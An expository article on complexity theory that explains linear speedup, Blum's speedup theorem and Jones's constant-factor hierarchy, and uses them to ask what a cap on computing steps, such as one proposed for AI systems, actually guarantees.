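# Speedup theorems and what a limit on computing steps guarantees

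## What does a limit on steps count, and what is it claimed to do?

A speedup theorem is a proof that for every program of a certain kind, there is a faster program that does the same job. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) proved an early, mild one in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, showing that programs on the machines they studied can always be sped up by a constant factor, such as two. Two years later, the computer scientist Manuel Blum published a stranger one, about tasks that have no fastest program. For every program that does such a task, there is another that is far faster, and a third that is far faster than the second.

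People often assume that limiting the number of steps a computer may take also limits what it can do. Proposals to cap the computation of AI systems rest on some version of this assumption. How relevant speedup theorems are to it depends on what counts as a step and what exactly the limit should guarantee.

### Programs, inputs and machines

A program here is a finite list of fixed rules that works for every input of some kind. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, describe each rule as a mechanical instruction to read a symbol, write a symbol on a scratch pad, and then either stop or choose the next rule. The size of an input, written n, is normally the number of symbols needed to write it, so 1,000,000 has size 7 in decimal notation. A program's running time is the number of steps it takes before it stops. Inputs of equal size can need different numbers of steps, so theorists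 usually quote the worst case, which is the largest number for any input of size n. A function is computable if some program computes it correctly on every input. All the tasks and problems below are computable.

Counting steps requires a machine model, an exact description of an idealised computer and what it can do in one step. The standard model is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing devised in the 1930s. It has a control unit with a finite number of internal states, a tape divided into squares that each hold one symbol, and a head that rests on one of the squares. In one step the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol in its place, moves the head by at most one square and changes its state. A multitape machine has several tapes, each with its own head, and all the heads can act in the same step. Hartmanis and Stearns chose the multitape version because they thought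 it closer to a working computer, and because extra tapes affect speed.

A small task shows how much difference the number of tapes can make. The task is to decide whether a given word of n letters is a palindrome, a word that reads the same in both directions, like "level". With a single tape, the obvious method is to cross off matching ends. The machine erases the first letter while storing it in its internal state, moves the head to the far end, checks and erases the last letter, and comes back for the next pair. With k letters left, a round trip takes 2k + 1 steps, and on a palindrome all the trips together take (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 steps. Arora and Barak write out, rule by rule, a faster method that uses more tapes. Their machine copies the word onto a second tape, returns the first head to the start of the word, and then runs the two heads in opposite directions, comparing letters as they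 go. They put the total at under 3n steps, but their rules, followed exactly, take 3n + 4.

| Letters in the palindrome | Crossing off, one tape | Copying, several tapes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 66 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | 3,004 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,001,500,001 | 3,000,004 |

The same step budget, the maximum number of steps a program may take before it must stop, therefore allows very different input lengths on the two machines. With a budget of one million steps, the copying method can handle palindromes of up to 333,332 letters, while crossing off can handle only up to 1,412.

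No one-tape program can reduce the walking by more than a constant factor. The proof is a lower bound, which is a proof that every program for a task needs at least a certain number of steps. York University's *Time lower bound for palindromes* (2008) gives the intuition that the letters to compare lie far apart, and the head can carry only a little information per trip. To make this exact, take the 2^m palindromes of length 4m that consist of a word of m letters, each a or b, then 2m copies of c, then the word backwards. Choose a boundary between two squares in the stretch of c's, and list the machine's internal state each time the head crosses it.

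If two different palindromes gave the same list, each at some boundary in its middle stretch, we could cut both words at those boundaries and join the left part of the first to the right part of the second. The machine would behave on the left part exactly as it did on the first palindrome, and on the right part exactly as it did on the second, so it would accept the joined word, which is not a palindrome. A correct machine must therefore produce different lists for different palindromes. But a machine with q states has at most q^(ℓ+1) lists of length ℓ or less, so there are too few short lists for all 2^m palindromes. For at least one palindrome, every list in the middle stretch has a length of about m/log₂ q or more. That stretch has roughly 2m boundaries, and each crossing is a step, so the total grows like m². The bound still depends on q, so the proof shows how the running time must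 grow but does not fix the constant. Katz (2007), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, uses the same argument to separate one-tape from two-tape machines, and remarks that such direct lower bounds are rare.

Real computers are usually idealised as random-access machines, or RAMs, rather than as machines that move along a tape. *Notes on Random Access Machine (RAM) Model* (Ruppert, 2025) describes a version whose memory is an unlimited row of numbered registers, each holding a whole number. An instruction can copy a number, add or subtract two numbers, halve one, jump to another line of the program, or halt. The program can go straight to register 5,000 without passing the registers before it. It can decide whether a string is a palindrome with a fixed number of instructions per pair of letters, so the running time again grows in proportion to n.

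Even here, there is a choice of how to count steps. Under unit cost, every instruction counts as one step, however long its numbers are. Under bit cost, the count rises with the number of digits. Cook (1983), in *An Overview of Computational Complexity*, shows how unit cost can go wrong. A machine that can multiply in one step can start with 2 and square it a hundred times, and the result has about 2^100 bits, more than all the storage media in the world could hold. (Ruppert's list leaves out multiplication, and an addition lengthens a number by at most one bit.) Cook concluded that the field had found "no single clear answer" to the question of what a step is.

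He was reassured that the rival models can imitate one another with a tolerable slowdown, in general at most squaring the running time. Hartmanis and Stearns had proved this for a one-tape machine imitating a multitape one. Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, proved that a multitape Turing machine can do the work of a RAM with running time T in T² steps if the time counted for each RAM instruction depends on the length of the numbers involved, and in T³ if every instruction counts the same. Theorists tend to regard such slowdowns as minor, since a power of a polynomial is still a polynomial. They matter more to someone who has set a limit of a million steps, because the square of a million is a trillion. Cook and Reckhow thought it essential to specify the model when quoting lower bounds.

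### Blum's two axioms

Blum's way around the question was to prove theorems that hold for any sensible notion of cost. A complexity measure, in his sense, assigns a cost to each program on each input and satisfies two axioms. Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, give them in this form:

1. The cost of a program on an input is a definite number exactly when the program halts on that input.
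2. There is a procedure that takes any program, any input and any number m, and always determines whether the cost is m.

Running time qualifies as a measure of cost. It is defined exactly when a program halts, and we can check whether it equals m by running the program for m steps and seeing whether it halts on the last one. Memory also qualifies, provided we leave the cost undefined for programs that never halt.

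A measure that assigns zero to every program on every input breaks the first axiom, because it gives a number even when the program never halts. Assigning zero only when the program halts, and leaving the measure undefined otherwise, satisfies the first axiom but breaks the second. A procedure that could always determine whether the value is zero would decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, and Turing proved that no program can do that.

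Some odd measures satisfy the axioms, such as the square of the number of steps. But any theorem that follows from the axioms alone, like Blum's speedup theorem, applies to both time and memory on single-tape, multi-tape and random-access machines, so it still holds if we redefine a step.

### Almost everywhere and infinitely often

Theorems about running time nearly always allow exceptions. A statement holds "almost everywhere" if it holds on all but finitely many inputs, and "infinitely often" if it holds on infinitely many inputs, though perhaps not on most.

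The palindrome methods illustrate both. A machine whose tapes are all writable can run either of them, so they count as two programs on one model. Crossing off is slightly faster on palindromes of up to four letters and slower on all longer ones, so copying has the shorter worst-case running time for all but finitely many n. Compared word by word, however, crossing off is faster infinitely often. There are infinitely many words whose first and last letters differ, and on these crossing off finds the mismatch on its first trip and stops after n + 2 steps, while copying needs 2n + 4.

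Theorists allow finitely many exceptions because any program can carry a table of ready-made answers for a finite number of inputs. Hartmanis and Stearns used this to show that two infinite sequences of digits that differ in only finitely many places are equally hard to print under their classification, because a little extra memory in the control unit covers the differences. If a lower bound were stated for every input, and were higher than the time it takes to read the input and look up an answer, anyone could refute it by putting one of those inputs in a table. But a table cannot keep a program fast as n grows without end, because it holds only finitely many answers.

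The two notions differ enough that Hartmanis and Hopcroft need a separate proof for each. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. They first build a function for which every program's resource use exceeds f(n) on infinitely many inputs n. Here n is the input itself, a whole number. The construction goes through the inputs in order and assigns a program to each, returning to every program infinitely many times. At input n, it checks whether the assigned program finishes with resource use of at most f(n). If so, the new function's value is that program's answer plus one. Otherwise, its value is 0. A program that computes the new function must therefore exceed f(n) at every input assigned to it, since otherwise its answer there would be wrong. Building a function that differs somewhere from the output of each program on a list is called diagonalization.

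A program could still be slow on its scheduled inputs and fast on all others. The second construction rules this out by dropping the schedule. At each n, it looks through the programs numbered below n for the first one that finishes within f(n) steps and that the new function has not yet contradicted. It then makes the function's value at n differ from that program's output. Any program that finished within f(n) steps for infinitely many n would eventually be selected and contradicted. So every program that computes the resulting function takes more than f(n) steps for all but finitely many n. The function needs only the values 0 and 1, so the long running time does not come from writing out long answers.

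So for any limit on steps, however high, there are tasks that no program can finish within it. The proof does not show whether any program can finish such a task in close to that number of steps.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that a step limit restricts what a computer can do has at least three meanings, depending on what is held fixed.

On the program reading, the limit applies to one fixed program, which can do only so much in B steps. This is close to a truism. For example, Arora and Barak's palindrome program spends its first 2,003 steps on a 1,000-letter word copying and rewinding. If it is stopped at step 2,000, it gives no answer, because it has not yet compared any letters. Speedup theorems don't change this, because a faster palindrome program would be a different program.

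On the task reading, the program can vary, but each task has a least number of steps, below which no program succeeds. People easily mistake the program reading for this one, and Tell warns students in the course slides *Complexity Theory* that a running time belongs to one specific algorithm and is not the complexity of a problem. The usual definition of a problem's complexity connects the two readings through the best program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, for instance, measures a problem by the running time of the most efficient algorithm that decides it. That works well for palindromes on one tape, where the lower bound and the crossing-off method both grow like n², but it assumes that a most efficient algorithm exists. Hartmanis and Hopcroft attach costs to algorithms rather than functions because every computable function has infinitely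 many programs, and for some functions none of them is best. Blum's theorem proves that such functions exist, which directly contradicts the task reading.

A person who imposes a limit usually wants more than either of these, because they do not know which program will run and may not know the task. The ceiling reading meets that need. It says that the best result any program can reach in B steps, including programs nobody has written yet, is limited, and that we can know the limit. The natural way to find the ceiling would be to look up the least number of steps each task of concern requires and compare it with B. If some tasks have no least number, this method fails for them, so the speedup theorems' challenge to the task reading also threatens the ceiling reading.

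That threatens the claim but does not yet refute it. There may be other ways to establish a ceiling, and the tasks without a fastest program may not be tasks that anyone cares about. Blum's theorem compares programs on all but finitely many inputs, whereas a limit in practice is a single number B, and a program that stops within B steps can read only so much of its input. All the inputs that matter under the limit could therefore be among the theorem's exceptions.

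## Can every program be made twice as fast?

On a multitape Turing machine, nearly every slow program has an equivalent that runs twice as fast, and others that run ten or a thousand times as fast, provided the alphabet (the set of symbols a square of tape can hold) is not fixed. This is the linear speedup theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns. Textbooks usually state that if a Turing machine with k ≥ 2 tapes solves a problem in f(n) steps on inputs of length n, then for any c > 0 another k-tape machine solves it in at most f(n)/c + 2n + 3 steps.

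The term 2n + 3 counts the steps used to prepare the input. It becomes negligible for long inputs if f(n) grows faster than every fixed multiple of n, as n² does. Its exact value depends on small details in the definition of the machine; for example, *Computability and Complexity* (Jones, 1997) has 2n + 4.

### How the packing works

The new machine stores each block of m old symbols in one square, as a single new symbol. With m = 3, the nine squares a b b a b a a b b become three squares holding (abb), (aba) and (abb). The alphabet needs a symbol for every possible block. The control unit tracks which of the m places in the block the old head would be on.

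Jones divides the new machine's work into three phases:

1. It reads the input one symbol at a time, collects m symbols in its control unit, writes them as one block on a second tape, and repeats this to the end of the input. Then it moves the second head back to the first block. All this takes about n + n/m steps.
2. It imitates the old machine in rounds. Each round does the work of m old steps in at most six new ones.
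3. It writes the answer in the old alphabet, which takes one step.

A round begins with the head moving one square left, two right and one left again. During these four steps, the control unit stores the contents of three neighbouring blocks. The old head can travel at most m squares in m steps, so it cannot get beyond those blocks. The result of the m steps therefore depends only on the three blocks, the old state and the old head's place in the middle block. There are finitely many combinations of these, so the designer can work out each result in advance and build it in as a rule. The old machine writes on at most m adjacent squares in m steps, and these lie in one block or two neighbouring ones. The new machine can update them and put its head in the right place in two more steps. If there are several tapes, all the heads do this at once, so a round still takes six steps.

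With m = 3, the new machine is slower because it takes six steps to do what the old one did in three. The two are equally fast at m = 6, and a tenfold speedup needs m = 60.

The crossing-off program for palindromes has one tape, so the construction gives it a second. Its tape symbols are a, b and the blank it leaves when it erases a letter. With blocks of 60 symbols, its steps on a 1,000-letter palindrome fall from 501,501 to about 52,150, but the alphabet grows from 3 symbols to 3^60, or about 4 × 10^28. The control unit grows even more, because it has to hold three blocks at a time. Each old state needs up to 60 × 3^180 new ones, or about 5 × 10^87, while the observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10^80 atoms.

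These figures are for the textbook construction, and the original one needs fewer symbols. Hartmanis and Stearns packed symbols in pairs and always kept the neighbouring symbols in the control unit, so the machine needed no extra steps to read them. Each step of their new machine simulates two steps of the old one. Repeating the construction four times gives a sixteenfold speedup with 3^16 symbols, about 43 million. The alphabet still grows exponentially with the speedup.

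### What a packed step costs

The packed machine still uses the crossing-off method. On the same 1,000 letters, the copying method takes 3,004 steps without packing. Crossing off takes 167 times as many, and on a million letters it takes about 167,000 times as many. Packing in blocks of 60 makes crossing off at most about ten times faster, however long the word is.

Each step of the packed machine also does more. A square with three possible symbols holds about 1.6 bits of information, and a square with 3^60 holds about 95. Suppose we weight each step by the number of old symbols in the square it reads, in the spirit of bit cost. A round of six steps then has a total weight of 6 × 60 = 360, while the 60 old steps it replaces have a total weight of 60. By this measure, the packed machine does six times as much work as the original. Larger blocks don't help, because with m old symbols per square,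 a round always has weight 6m and replaces m old steps. The more economical construction at best matches the original machine, since it handles sixteen old symbols per step to do sixteen old steps.

The speedup comes from counting time in larger units. Regan, in *Linear Speed-Up, Information Vicinity, and Finite-State Machines*, calls the compression "really an illusion" and accepts that the theorem can be criticised as an artifact of changeable units. In his own machine model, which passes whole blocks of data through small finite-state devices, linear speedup holds if the time counted for using a device depends only on its number of states. Regan then tried a more realistic measure, in which the time also rises with the size of the device's alphabet. Assuming a plausible hypothesis about efficient programs that he had not proved, linear speedup fails under this measure, because the machine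 can solve some problems only if it gets more time by some constant factor.

Theorists disagree about whether the theorem is a defect of the Turing machine or a useful warning. Hartmanis and Stearns counted it in favour of their classification of problems, which faster components do not change. Jones cites Christos Papadimitriou's textbook for the similar view that hardware advances make constants meaningless, so one should write "proportional to n²" rather than 2n². Jones objects that people often compare programs on the same computer, whose word size is fixed, and that the proof amounts to "a change of hardware". Both positions seem right for their own purposes, since constants matter when setting a step budget but not when classifying problems by growth.

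### Where the theorem stops

Packing makes a program faster only if the program runs long enough to save more steps than the packing takes. Jones gives the example of a machine that checks whether a row of n ones has even length in about n steps. If it handles the ones in pairs, the check takes only n/2 steps, but packing the pairs and returning to the start take n + n/2. The total is 2n steps, about twice as many as the original machine needs.

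A careful version of the construction still speeds up programs whose running time is a larger multiple of n. *Multitape Alphabet Enlargement and the Linear Speedup Theorem* (Salamon and Wehar, 2026) gives exact figures. Salamon and Wehar wrote a proof of the theorem that the proof-checking program Isabelle can verify, using Anthropic's Claude models for the proof engineering. Their construction follows a textbook by Hopcroft and Ullman and takes eight steps per round instead of six, because they found that version cleaner to verify. If a machine takes at most dn + b steps, then for any whole number q there is another machine that does the same job in at most n + n/q + 28 + 8d + 8b steps.

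For the copying program, which takes 3n + 4 steps, q = 10 gives a bound of 1.1n + 84, or 1,184 steps for 1,000 letters. This requires blocks of at least 270 symbols, and therefore an alphabet of more than 10^128 symbols. The program can become more than twice as fast on long words, but never four times as fast, because a machine has to read every letter before it accepts a palindrome, and the input has only one letter per square.

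Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem does not have this linear term because their machines have no input. The machines start with blank tapes and print an endless sequence of digits, and they may print several digits on one square. If each digit must have its own square, printing n digits takes at least n steps, so writing the output imposes the same linear minimum that reading an input does.

With a single tape, the threshold is higher. The machine must write the packed copy on the tape that holds the input, so it has to carry each block back past the unpacked letters. The block that ends at square im has to travel to square i, and the round trips take about n²/m steps in total. If the program takes n² steps or more, larger blocks make the packing time as small a fraction of the running time as we like, and linear speedup holds. If the running time grows more slowly than n², packing alone eventually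 takes longer than the original program. The packing time rules out only this method, but linear speedup on one tape provably fails for some of these shorter running times.

The n² threshold also appears in *Speed-up theorem without tape compression* (1990), which deals with nondeterministic machines. Such a machine may have a choice of moves at each step, and it accepts an input if at least one series of choices leads to acceptance. The paper proves that, for every k, any one-tape machine of this kind with a running time of at least n² has an equivalent that is k times faster and writes only zeroes and ones. So fixing the alphabet is not always enough to block linear speedup. But there are only finitely many machines with a given alphabet and number of states, so an unending series of faster machines must use more and more states instead of a larger alphabet.

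Linear speedup also depends on the shape of the memory. In t steps, a head on a tape can reach 2t + 1 squares. In half the time it can reach about half as many, and blocks twice as large make up the difference. If the memory is instead a tree in which every square leads to two more, the head can reach about 2^t squares in t steps but only about 2^(t/2) in half the time, and no fixed block size makes up for that. Regan contends that linear speedup requires a memory in which the number of reachable squares grows no faster than some power of t. He says his general argument is not a proof, though Martin Hühne had proved that tree memories do not allow speedup by a machine that imitates the original as it goes along.

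All the popular random-access machines are on the tree's side of this line, since they can compute a huge register number quickly and go straight to that register. Physical computers may be on the other side. Regan cites an argument by Feldman and Shapiro that physics limits the growth to at most t³, because memory takes up space and signals take time to cross it. On that view, the idealised random-access machine resists linear speedup partly because it can go straight to a distant register, which no large physical computer can do.

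### A language in which constant factors matter

Jones found a model of computation in which the speedup theorem is false, a small programming language called I with only one variable. Its only data are trees, built from a single basic item, *nil*, by joining smaller trees in pairs. A program can join two trees, take one apart, store a result in its variable, and repeat a group of commands until a tree is *nil*. Each of these operations counts as one step. The language has no alphabet to enlarge, so making a program longer does not let any single step do more work.

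Jones proved that there is a constant b such that, for every a ≥ 1, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in a·b·n steps but no program can solve it in a·n steps. Here n is the size of the input tree.

The proof depends on a universal program, which takes the text of any program p and an input, and produces the output that p would give. It repeatedly finds the next operation in p's text and carries it out. Because every program in I consists of the same few operations on one variable, the universal program needs at most k of its own operations to simulate each operation of p, where k is the same for every p, however long.

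Jones adds a clock, a list with one item for each step that p may take. The universal program removes an item whenever it completes an operation of p, and stops running p when the list is empty.

He then builds a program D that takes a program p of size n as input. D sets the clock to a·n and runs p on p's own text. If p answers yes in time, D answers no. Otherwise, D answers yes.

Suppose some program p solved the same problem as D in at most a·n steps. If we give D the text of p, the clock allows enough time for p to finish, and D then gives the opposite of p's answer. So p and D disagree on that input, which contradicts the assumption. D needs at most c·a·n steps to set the clock, k·a·n to run p, and a fixed number e to reverse the answer. The total is at most a·b·n, where b = c + k + e.

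The construction again uses diagonalization, with the running time carefully counted. Jones reports that two programmers, Hesselund and Dahl, wrote it out in full and obtained b = 249. Ben-Amram and Jones (1999) reduced this to 232. So in this language, multiplying the time by 232 always lets programs solve more yes-or-no problems, at least for time limits proportional to n.

It follows that a program's running time cannot always be halved. If every program in I had an equivalent that was twice as fast, doubling a time limit would never bring new problems within reach. But eight doublings multiply the limit by 256, which is more than 232, so at least one doubling in any eight must do so. The proof does not show which one, and in 1997 Jones left open whether b could be lowered to just above 1.

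The same argument does not work for Turing machines because the number k depends on the machine being imitated. A universal Turing machine has a fixed alphabet. If it writes in zeroes and ones, it needs 96 squares to represent each symbol of a machine that has 3^60 symbols. Imitating a machine with a larger alphabet would take more squares per symbol, so no single k covers every machine. The known proofs that more time helps a multitape Turing machine therefore require the time to increase by more than a constant factor.

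In a version of Jones's language with any number of variables, the time the universal program takes to find a variable depends on how many the simulated program has, and Jones could not say whether the theorem held there. He did extend it beyond his original language to a simple random-access machine that can add or subtract only 1. Blass and Gurevich, in *The Linear Time Hierarchy Theorems for Abstract State Machines and RAMs*, proved it for random-access machines and for another general model of computation. Ben-Amram and Jones (2000), in *Computational complexity via programming languages*, showed that constant factors matter for nondeterministic programs too.

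### What a step budget has to specify

Here is the longest palindrome that the crossing-off program is sure to finish within a budget of a million steps, for different block sizes. The figures for the packed versions come from the bound f(n)/c + 2n + 3.

| Old symbols per square | Alphabet | Speedup factor c | Longest palindrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | none | 1,412 |
| 60 | about 4 × 10^28 | 10 | 4,450 |
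| 6,000 | about 10^2,863 | 1,000 | 42,764 |

The budget and the method are the same in every row, but the last machine can handle words thirty times as long as the first. Nobody could build it, but a rule that limits only the number of steps allows it. For a Turing machine, the rule would also have to fix the alphabet, the number of tapes and, as the nondeterministic case shows, sometimes the size of the control unit.

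The corresponding details of an ordinary computer are its word size and instruction set. An instruction that adds eight pairs of numbers at once is one step if we count instructions and eight if we count additions. A limit on the number of instructions would therefore allow more computation whenever a manufacturer introduced an instruction that handled more numbers at once, even if nobody changed the limit or found a better program.

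Theorists who want to compare programs fairly fix the machine the programs run on. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* measures every program on one universal machine with a fixed number of heads and symbols. This rules out the linear speedup theorem, which the paper's author calls "cheating somewhat anyway".

Fixing how much work counts as one step rules out only the speedups that come from making steps larger. A better method could still take fewer steps on the same machine.

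## Are there problems with no fastest program?

Some functions have no fastest program on any machine, even if we ignore constant factors and far larger differences in speed. Blum proved this in *A Machine-Independent Theory of the Complexity of Recursive Functions* (1967). For every program that computes such a function, "another program exists for computing the function very much faster".

We can decide in advance how much faster the new program should be. Let r be any computable function that turns a number of steps into a larger one, such as r(m) = m² or r(m) = 2^m. Suppose one program takes T(n) steps on input n, and another program for the same function takes S(n) steps. The second program is r-faster than the first if r(S(n)) ≤ T(n) for all but finitely many n. Blum's theorem states that for every computable function r, there is a computable function f such that every program for f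 has an r-faster program for f. Such a function f has r-speedup.

If r(m) = 2^m and we measure running time, an r-faster program takes at most log₂ T(n) steps, where T(n) is the number the original program takes. If the original takes 2^1000 steps on some large input, the new one takes at most 1,000. The theorem also applies to the new program, so a third program takes at most log₂ log₂ T(n) steps, which is fewer than ten here, and the process can be repeated without end.

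The chain of faster programs can continue forever because the theorem lets each program exceed its time bound on finitely many inputs, which differ from program to program. On an input where T(n) is 2^1000, taking the logarithm five times gives less than one step. The bounds can therefore hold for at most four of the faster programs there, and the input must be an exception for every later one. On larger inputs, where T(n) is larger, the bounds can hold for more programs.

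We choose r before f, and this order matters because no single f works for every r, as long as programs have to read their input. Given any program for f, we can choose an increasing r such that r(m) is greater than the program's cost on every input of up to m digits. Any other program for f needs at least m steps to read an input of m digits, so applying r to its cost gives a number greater than the first program's cost. The other program is therefore not r-faster. We choose the faster program last, so both it and the list of exceptions can depend on the program it has to beat.

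Linear speedup applies to nearly every slow program, but it saves only a constant factor. The saving from Blum's theorem can be as large as we like, even if we fix the alphabet and the instruction set, but the theorem applies only to certain functions. The same paper describes another function that has a "nearly quickest" program.

### A limit for every program

The theorem is easy to state, but van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, complained that nobody had found an easy proof. The clearest proof he knew was by Hartmanis and Hopcroft, who measured memory instead of time. Memory is simpler to handle because a program can reuse it. If a program runs ten simulations one after another, its running time is at least the sum of theirs, but it needs only as much memory as the largest simulation uses, plus a little for keeping track.

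The proof uses a list of all one-tape Turing machines, called programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The space a program takes on input n, where n is a whole number, is the number of tape squares it uses. Hartmanis and Hopcroft adjust the machines so that none can loop for ever on a finite stretch of tape, so a program that never halts uses more and more squares. They also order the list so that program i has at most i tape symbols, which puts a packed machine with 3^60 symbols very late in the list.

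We can assume that r is increasing and grows at least as fast as 2^m, and that a machine can mark off exactly r(m) squares without using any others. If r lacks one of these properties, we replace it with a larger function that has them all, since any program that is faster by the larger function is also r-faster.

Now define a function h by h(1) = 1 and h(n) = r(h(n − 1)) + 1. If r(m) = 2^m, its first five values are 1, 3, 9, 513 and 2^513 + 1, which is about 2.7 × 10^154. Since h(n) is greater than r(h(n − 1)), a program that needs at most h(n − 1) squares is r-faster than one that needs at least h(n).

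Hartmanis and Hopcroft construct f by diagonalization, with a different memory limit for each program. At input n, the limit for program i is h(n − i). Program 1 has the highest limit, and each later program has a much lower one. The value f(n) comes from this procedure:

1. Go through programs 1 to n − 1, leaving out any that an earlier input has cancelled.
2. Find the lowest-numbered program i that halts on n using fewer than h(n − i) squares.
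3. If there is one, let f(n) be its answer plus one, and cancel it. If there is none, let f(n) be 0.

Canceling a program means crossing it off the list for good. This is safe because f now differs from the program at n, so the program cannot compute f. The procedure always finishes because each program we test either halts or reaches its limit.

This example uses three made-up programs and r(m) = 2^m. Program 1 never halts. Program 2 uses 20 squares on every input and always answers 7. Program 3 uses 5 squares and always answers 0.

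| Input n | Limit for program 2 | Limit for program 3 | Result | f(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | no program is under its limit | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 | no program is under its limit | 0 |
| 6 | 513 | 9 | cancel program 2 | 8 |
| 7 | already cancelled | 513 | cancel program 3 | 1 |

At input 6, both programs are under their limits, but the procedure cancels only one program per input, so it leaves program 3 for a later input. Program 1 always reaches its limit, however high the limit is, so the procedure never cancels it.

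Therefore, if program i computes f, it needs at least h(n − i) squares for all but finitely many n. Only i − 1 programs come before it in the list, and the procedure cancels each at most once, so after some input the procedure cancels no more of them. If program i used fewer than h(n − i) squares on a later input n, it would be the lowest-numbered uncancelled program under its limit. The procedure would then set f(n) to program i's answer plus one, so program i would not compute f.

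### Leaving programs out

The lower bound is weaker for programs with higher numbers, so programs later in the list could be faster. Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that faster programs do exist, since for every k some program computes f with at most h(n − k) squares for all but finitely many n.

The obvious program for f follows the procedure from the beginning. In the example, it tests program 1 at every input, using h(n − 1) squares each time before it stops the simulation. This work is wasted because program 1 never halts. Another program could skip program 1 and still get every value right, using at most h(n − 2) squares for any simulation.

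The same works for the first k programs on the list, for any k. The procedure cancels each of these programs at most once, so there is an input v after which it cancels none of them. The new program has a table, built into its control unit, of the values of f up to v and the programs that the procedure has cancelled by then. For an input n beyond v, it goes through the inputs from v + 1 to n, simulating only programs numbered above k, and works out which of them the procedure cancels. Such a table exists for every k, although no general method can find it.

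When n is large, the new program needs at most h(n − k) squares. Of the programs it still simulates, program k + 1 has the highest limit, h(n − k − 1). The new program has a fixed alphabet, so it may need up to i squares to represent one square of program i. Since i is less than n, each simulation needs at most n × h(n − k − 1) squares. This is less than h(n − k), because each value of h is at least exponential in the one before. The record of cancelled programs is small by comparison, and the new program can reuse the same squares by erasing each simulation before it starts another.

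With r(m) = 2^m, these are the limits at n = 8:

| Programs left out | Squares allowed, h(8 − k) |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2^(2^513 + 1) + 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 2^513 + 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 513 |
| 1 to 5 | 9 |

For n = 8, leaving out program 4 as well as the first three reduces the limit from about 2.7 × 10^154 squares to 513. These figures only illustrate the size of the drop, because the bounds hold for large n and a real program for f would probably have the answer for n = 8 in its table.

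We can now prove the theorem for memory. Suppose program i computes f. It needs at least h(n − i) squares almost everywhere. By leaving out programs 1 to i + 1, we get a program for f that needs at most h(n − i − 1) squares. Since h(n − i) is greater than r(h(n − i − 1)), the new program is r-faster. Its number must be higher than i, and we can repeat the argument with that number to get a program that is faster still.

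The speedup does not require f to take large values. If we let f(n) be 1 when the cancelled program answers 0, and 0 when it answers anything else, f still differs from that program and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, states the theorem for yes-or-no functions and concludes that they have "no even nearly optimal algorithm". In the version on the blog Computational Complexity (2005), r can also depend on the input, so we can demand larger savings on some inputs than on others.

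### From memory to time

The result carries over from memory to any other complexity measure because Blum's axioms imply that any two measures limit each other. With memory and time, for example, we take an input n and a number m, and pick out the programs from 1 to n whose memory or running time on n is exactly m. A procedure can find these programs by the second axiom, and they all halt on n by the first, so both of their costs are defined and we can compute the largest, R(n, m). Program i is among the programs we check once n is at least i, so if one of its costs is m, the other is at most R(n, m).

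For programs whose resource use grows faster than n, as it does for all programs for f, Hartmanis and Hopcroft replace this with an increasing function R(m) of the resource use alone. On one-tape Turing machines, R(m) = 2^(m²) is enough to relate time and memory. A machine with q states and s symbols that stays within m squares has at most q × m × s^m different configurations (combinations of state, head position and tape contents). A machine that repeated a configuration would loop forever, so one that halts must do so within that many steps, which is less than 2^(m²) for large m. Conversely, a machine can visit only one new square per step, so the number of squares it uses is at most one more than the number of steps it takes.

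To get r-speedup in time, we ask for a larger speedup in memory, R(r(R(m))). Let a program for f have running time T and memory L, and let the faster program have running time T′ and memory L′. The theorem for memory gives R(r(R(L′))) ≤ L. We also know T′ ≤ R(L′) and L ≤ R(T). Together, these give R(r(T′)) ≤ R(T), and because R is increasing, r(T′) ≤ T. To reduce the running time to its logarithm, for example, it is enough to construct f with a memory speedup of 2^(2^(2^(m² + 1))). This function is enormous but computable, and the theorem allows any computable function.

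Hartmanis and Hopcroft use the speedup theorem to compare two imaginary computers. One has a rich set of instructions and performs an astronomical number of them per second. The other has few instructions and performs one every hundred years. Both can run every algorithm, so a program that takes T seconds on the fast computer can be translated into one that takes at most H(T) seconds on the slow computer, where H is some gigantic computable function. Now let f be a function with r-speedup on the slow computer, where r is increasing and always greater than H. If the translated program computes f, then another program for f on the slow computer takes S seconds, where r(S) ≤ H(T). Since H(T) < r(T) and r is increasing, S is less than T.

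So for every program that computes f on the fast computer, there is a program for the slow one that finishes sooner on all but finitely many inputs. Any given program still runs faster on the fast computer, but for this f, the choice of program can matter more than the speed of any computer we specify in advance.

The functions in these proofs are extremely hard to compute, but much easier functions can also lack a fastest program if we ask for a smaller speedup. Van Emde Boas reports a result by Schnorr and Stumpf about running times on Turing machines that are only slightly longer than log n, which is roughly the number of digits in the input and so the time it takes to read it. Some yes-or-no functions with such running times have an endless chain of faster programs, each better than the last by more than any constant factor, though the savings are far smaller than a logarithm.

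### Speedups that depend on the whole running time

In Blum's theorem, r is fixed from the start and acts on one number at a time. Meyer and Fischer (1972) removed both restrictions in *Computational speed-up by effective operators*. An effective operator is a computable way of turning one function into another. To compute the new function at n, it can use the old function's values at any inputs. The operator is total if it turns every function that is defined everywhere into another such function. Meyer and Fischer proved that for every total effective operator, there is a computable function f such that every program for f has a faster one. If the original program has cost T and the faster one has cost S, then applying the operator to S gives a function that still does not exceed T.

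For example, the operator may apply S to its own result, so that the faster program's S must satisfy S(S(n)) ≤ T(n). If S(n) = n², then T(n) is at least n⁴. The requirement becomes much stronger for faster-growing S. Write t(n) for a tower of n twos, so that t(1) = 2, t(2) = 2^2 = 4, t(3) = 2^4 = 16 and t(4) = 2^16 = 65,536. If S(n) = t(n), then S(S(3)) = S(16) = t(16). A program with T(3) = t(16) would have a replacement with S(3) = 16. With r(m) = 2^m, Blum's theorem would guarantee only a reduction from t(16) to t(15).

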